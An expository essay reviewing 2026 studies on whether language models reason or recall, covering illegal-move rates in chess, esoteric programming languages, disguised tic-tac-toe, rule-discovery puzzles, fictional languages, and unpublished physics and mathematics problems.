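Because the rules of chess are the same in every position, Leonard Pleiss and two colleagues could compare familiar and unfamiliar material without changing any rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, they asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions of three kinds. The first 500 were openings that each appear at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the next 500, they made ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the last 500, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

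The table shows the percentage of models' proposed moves that were illegal. Each answer gave the move in two notations. The GPT-5 figures are based on the notation that names the starting and final squares, and the other figures on the standard notation of chess books.

| Model and reasoning setting | Common opening | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |
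| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

Claude's 72% includes 200 answers to random positions that were cut off at a limit of 1,024 tokens. The prompt required a move and at most three sentences of explanation in a fixed format, but in these cases Claude had begun to reason in ordinary text. Without these answers, its rate was 54.3%, still about 25 times its rate in common openings, though the excluded positions may not be typical. The test also favoured recall, because neither the settings nor the prompt allowed Claude to work out the position first.

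Random placement also makes positions harder by putting the side to move in check more often (54% of the random positions, against 0.4% of the common ones). A player in check must answer the threat to the king, so most otherwise legal moves become illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in only 0.9% of the others, so almost all its remaining errors were failures to notice or answer a check. Weaker models had trouble with more than checks. Even when not in check, GPT-4o made illegal moves more often in random positions than after random opening moves (51.7% against 32.7%).

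Pleiss and colleagues also used a chess engine to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in common openings, to 12, and by 65% in random positions, to 299. The average loss in random positions therefore went from about 16 times that in common openings to about 25 times. The researchers take this as a sign that chains of thought mainly amplify what a model has memorised.

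That conclusion depends on using a ratio. The percentages imply that the losses with minimal reasoning were about 51 in familiar positions and 846 in unfamiliar ones, a difference of 795. With moderate reasoning, the difference was 287. Measured by subtraction, like the default–counterfactual gap, the disadvantage in unfamiliar positions shrank by almost two-thirds. The ratio with minimal reasoning also had little room to be larger, because no loss could exceed 1,000, which limited the ratio to about 19. GPT-5 also made no illegal moves in the positions reached by random moves, none of which appear in the database.

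GPT-5 reasoned for longer in unfamiliar positions, using about 3,400 tokens per common opening, 11,800 after random moves and 17,000 for randomly placed pieces. Pleiss and colleagues argue that people would also become slower but would not break the rules more often. They cite an experiment in which chess players detected checks with an error rate below 1%, even in unfamiliar notation. That task was simpler, and nobody has tested people on these 1,500 positions. A fair comparison would also have to account for the models receiving each position as a line of letters and numbers, without a board.

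### Programs in obscure languages

Programming shows the largest difference between familiar and unfamiliar material. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five languages that hardly anyone uses. The models received the documentation for each obscure language. In the most generous condition, they also had up to five attempts and saw the output or error message after each one. For each language, the table gives the best score of any model under any condition, in per cent, and the number of GitHub projects tagged with the language's name.

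| Language | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 had the best scores in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, using its "xhigh" reasoning setting and error messages. No model solved any problem above the easiest of four levels in any of the five languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. By contrast, solved examples had greatly improved GPT-4's addition in base 9.

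These languages are rare, and their inventors made them difficult on purpose. Python adds two numbers with "a + b", but Brainfuck has only eight commands, so a program has to repeatedly subtract 1 from one memory cell and add 1 to its neighbour until the first cell reaches zero. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Befunge-98 programs run in all four directions across a grid. Sharma and Chopra consider the strange syntax a bigger obstacle than the lack of training data.

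Models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer tagged projects than Whitespace or Brainfuck, so exposure to a language does not explain the order of the scores. GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, though many of them did the wrong thing, while nearly all its programs in Whitespace and Unlambda were invalid. Experienced Python programmers who had just read a language's manual might not do well either, but the study did not test people.

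ThonPy, Wu and colleagues' version of Python in which list positions are numbered from 1, allowed a fairer comparison because it changed only one rule. Another useful test would give the models ordinary programming tools. A model could then write a Python program that produces Brainfuck code, much as GPT-4 used code to find positions in a shuffled alphabet. Success would show that the model can turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, but not that it can reason in Brainfuck.

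### Familiar games in disguise

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, took the opposite approach and made a well-known game look unfamiliar. Two players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. The game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged, as below, so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30, and no other three numbers do.

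| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 11 |
| 14 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 | 13 |

Six small and mid-sized models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent, at high reasoning effort where available. The table shows the percentage of their moves that were optimal, excluding positions where every move was equally good.

| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Numbers from 6 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.5 |
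| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 78.5 |

Four of the six models played at least as well in the disguised version of the game. If they had relied on remembered boards, they should have played worse. The other two lost about 10 points or more. In another version, which presented the game as a story about jumping across a river, the two models that did worse were instead Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen.

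The models may have recognised the disguised game as tic-tac-toe. Summaries of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe in about a quarter of cases in the version with the numbers from 6 to 14, and the model may have recognised the game more often without naming it. It could then have used what it knew about tic-tac-toe. Still, it chose a best move 99.1% of the time, so its success can't have depended on naming the game each time. The disguise could even make parts of the game easier, since a model can check sums directly instead of reading lines off a grid of symbols. The models wrote more tokens per move as the disguises became more elaborate, so they needed more reasoning to keep their scores stable.

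Rada and Lisý left the strongest models out of this comparison because those models already played ordinary tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. The same models lost every game of Connect Four against a moderately strong search program. Connect Four is a famous game with simple rules, so familiarity with a game does not guarantee good play. Researchers who tested only unfamiliar games would have attributed such losses to unfamiliarity.

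### Rules that the prompt states

When a model fails in an unfamiliar world, it may have failed to discover the rules or to apply them. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid, and the game marks the cells that break a rule after each failed attempt. Among 18 models, each at its highest reasoning setting, Anthropic's Fable-5 did best but solved only 24% of the levels in games with newly generated rules.

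On a separate set of eight games, the researchers told some models the rules. They scored each model out of 100 on how few actions it needed compared with people. With the rules, Anthropic's Opus-5 rose from 59.9 to 97.8 and solved all five levels in each of 40 runs. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, rose only from 8.0 to 10.1. Opus-5's main difficulty was therefore finding the rules, while the smaller model could not use them reliably even when told them.

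Wu and colleagues always stated the changed rule in the prompt, so the second condition is the one to compare with their tests. Opus-5's result suggests that a current model can apply explicit, unusual rules almost without fail, at least on small grids. Four of the eight games combined rules from a published video game, which may have been in Opus-5's training data, and the other four used newly generated rules. The human players had to discover the rules themselves, so the score of 97.8 does not mean that Opus-5 matched people who knew them.

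Ning and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 22 other games. With thinking switched off, its score on games with new rules rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It improved both on new combinations of the rules it had practised and on rules of a new kind, so it had learned more than the training rules. But its score remained very low, and the same training did not improve the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

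Tests with invented languages give models even less to copy. Emily Bender and her colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model in 2021. People often use it to claim that such models can only reproduce superficial patterns in text, such as which words tend to occur together. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by describing the rules of fictional languages to models in plain English. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and the prompts contained no examples of the output. Following a rule often meant writing something very unlike ordinary text.

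The researchers collected 50 answers per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with its thinking mode on and off. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. A model that only continued common word patterns could not have done this, because those patterns led away from the right answer.

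Zimmerman and colleagues say their result proves that models can do this, but they do not claim that models do it consistently. They mostly measured whether the answers changed in the direction the rule required, which is a lower standard than getting a sum right. They also had no familiar language of equal difficulty for comparison. The study therefore rules out the view that models cannot do this at all, which few of the researchers discussed so far would defend, and is compatible with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models both reason and recite.

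### New physics and mathematics

A model cannot recite a solution that has never been published. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. In several cases the researchers first marked the model wrong and then found that the error was in the human solution, so even a leaked answer key would not have given the model the right answer.

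The evidence from mathematics is broader. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, as the Xena Project notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

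These results refute the idea that language models only return stored answers. They also count against the prediction in *Faith and Fate* that compounding errors make long chains of reasoning hopeless. A proof checker rejects a proof with a single invalid step, so the models must either make very few errors or find and repair them. It is harder to say whether the proofs consist of familiar fragments, because human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known results and techniques. At least one proof seems to go beyond these. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said OpenAI's proof of it introduces a completely new construction.

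None of this measures the gap between default and counterfactual tasks. In Wu and colleagues' terms, an open problem is a new input *x* under the usual conditions *w*. The model can still use standard definitions, notation and theorems, which are common in its training text. A counterfactual task removes some of that support, even when the problem is easy. GPT-4's results in base 10 and base 9 showed that success on new inputs does not guarantee success under new conditions.

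Successes are also counted differently. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published results on fewer than one in ten. One correct proof solves an open problem, however many attempts failed, whereas the gap between factual and counterfactual performance depends on how often a model is right across all the questions in a test.

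To measure it in a current model, researchers could start with the physics calculations and rewrite each one for a world with a different law, such as one in which the electric force falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Physicists could solve both versions to check that they take about the same time, and the researchers could discard pairs in which the new law makes the mathematics harder. GPT-6 Astra would then answer both versions with the same reasoning setting and token limit.
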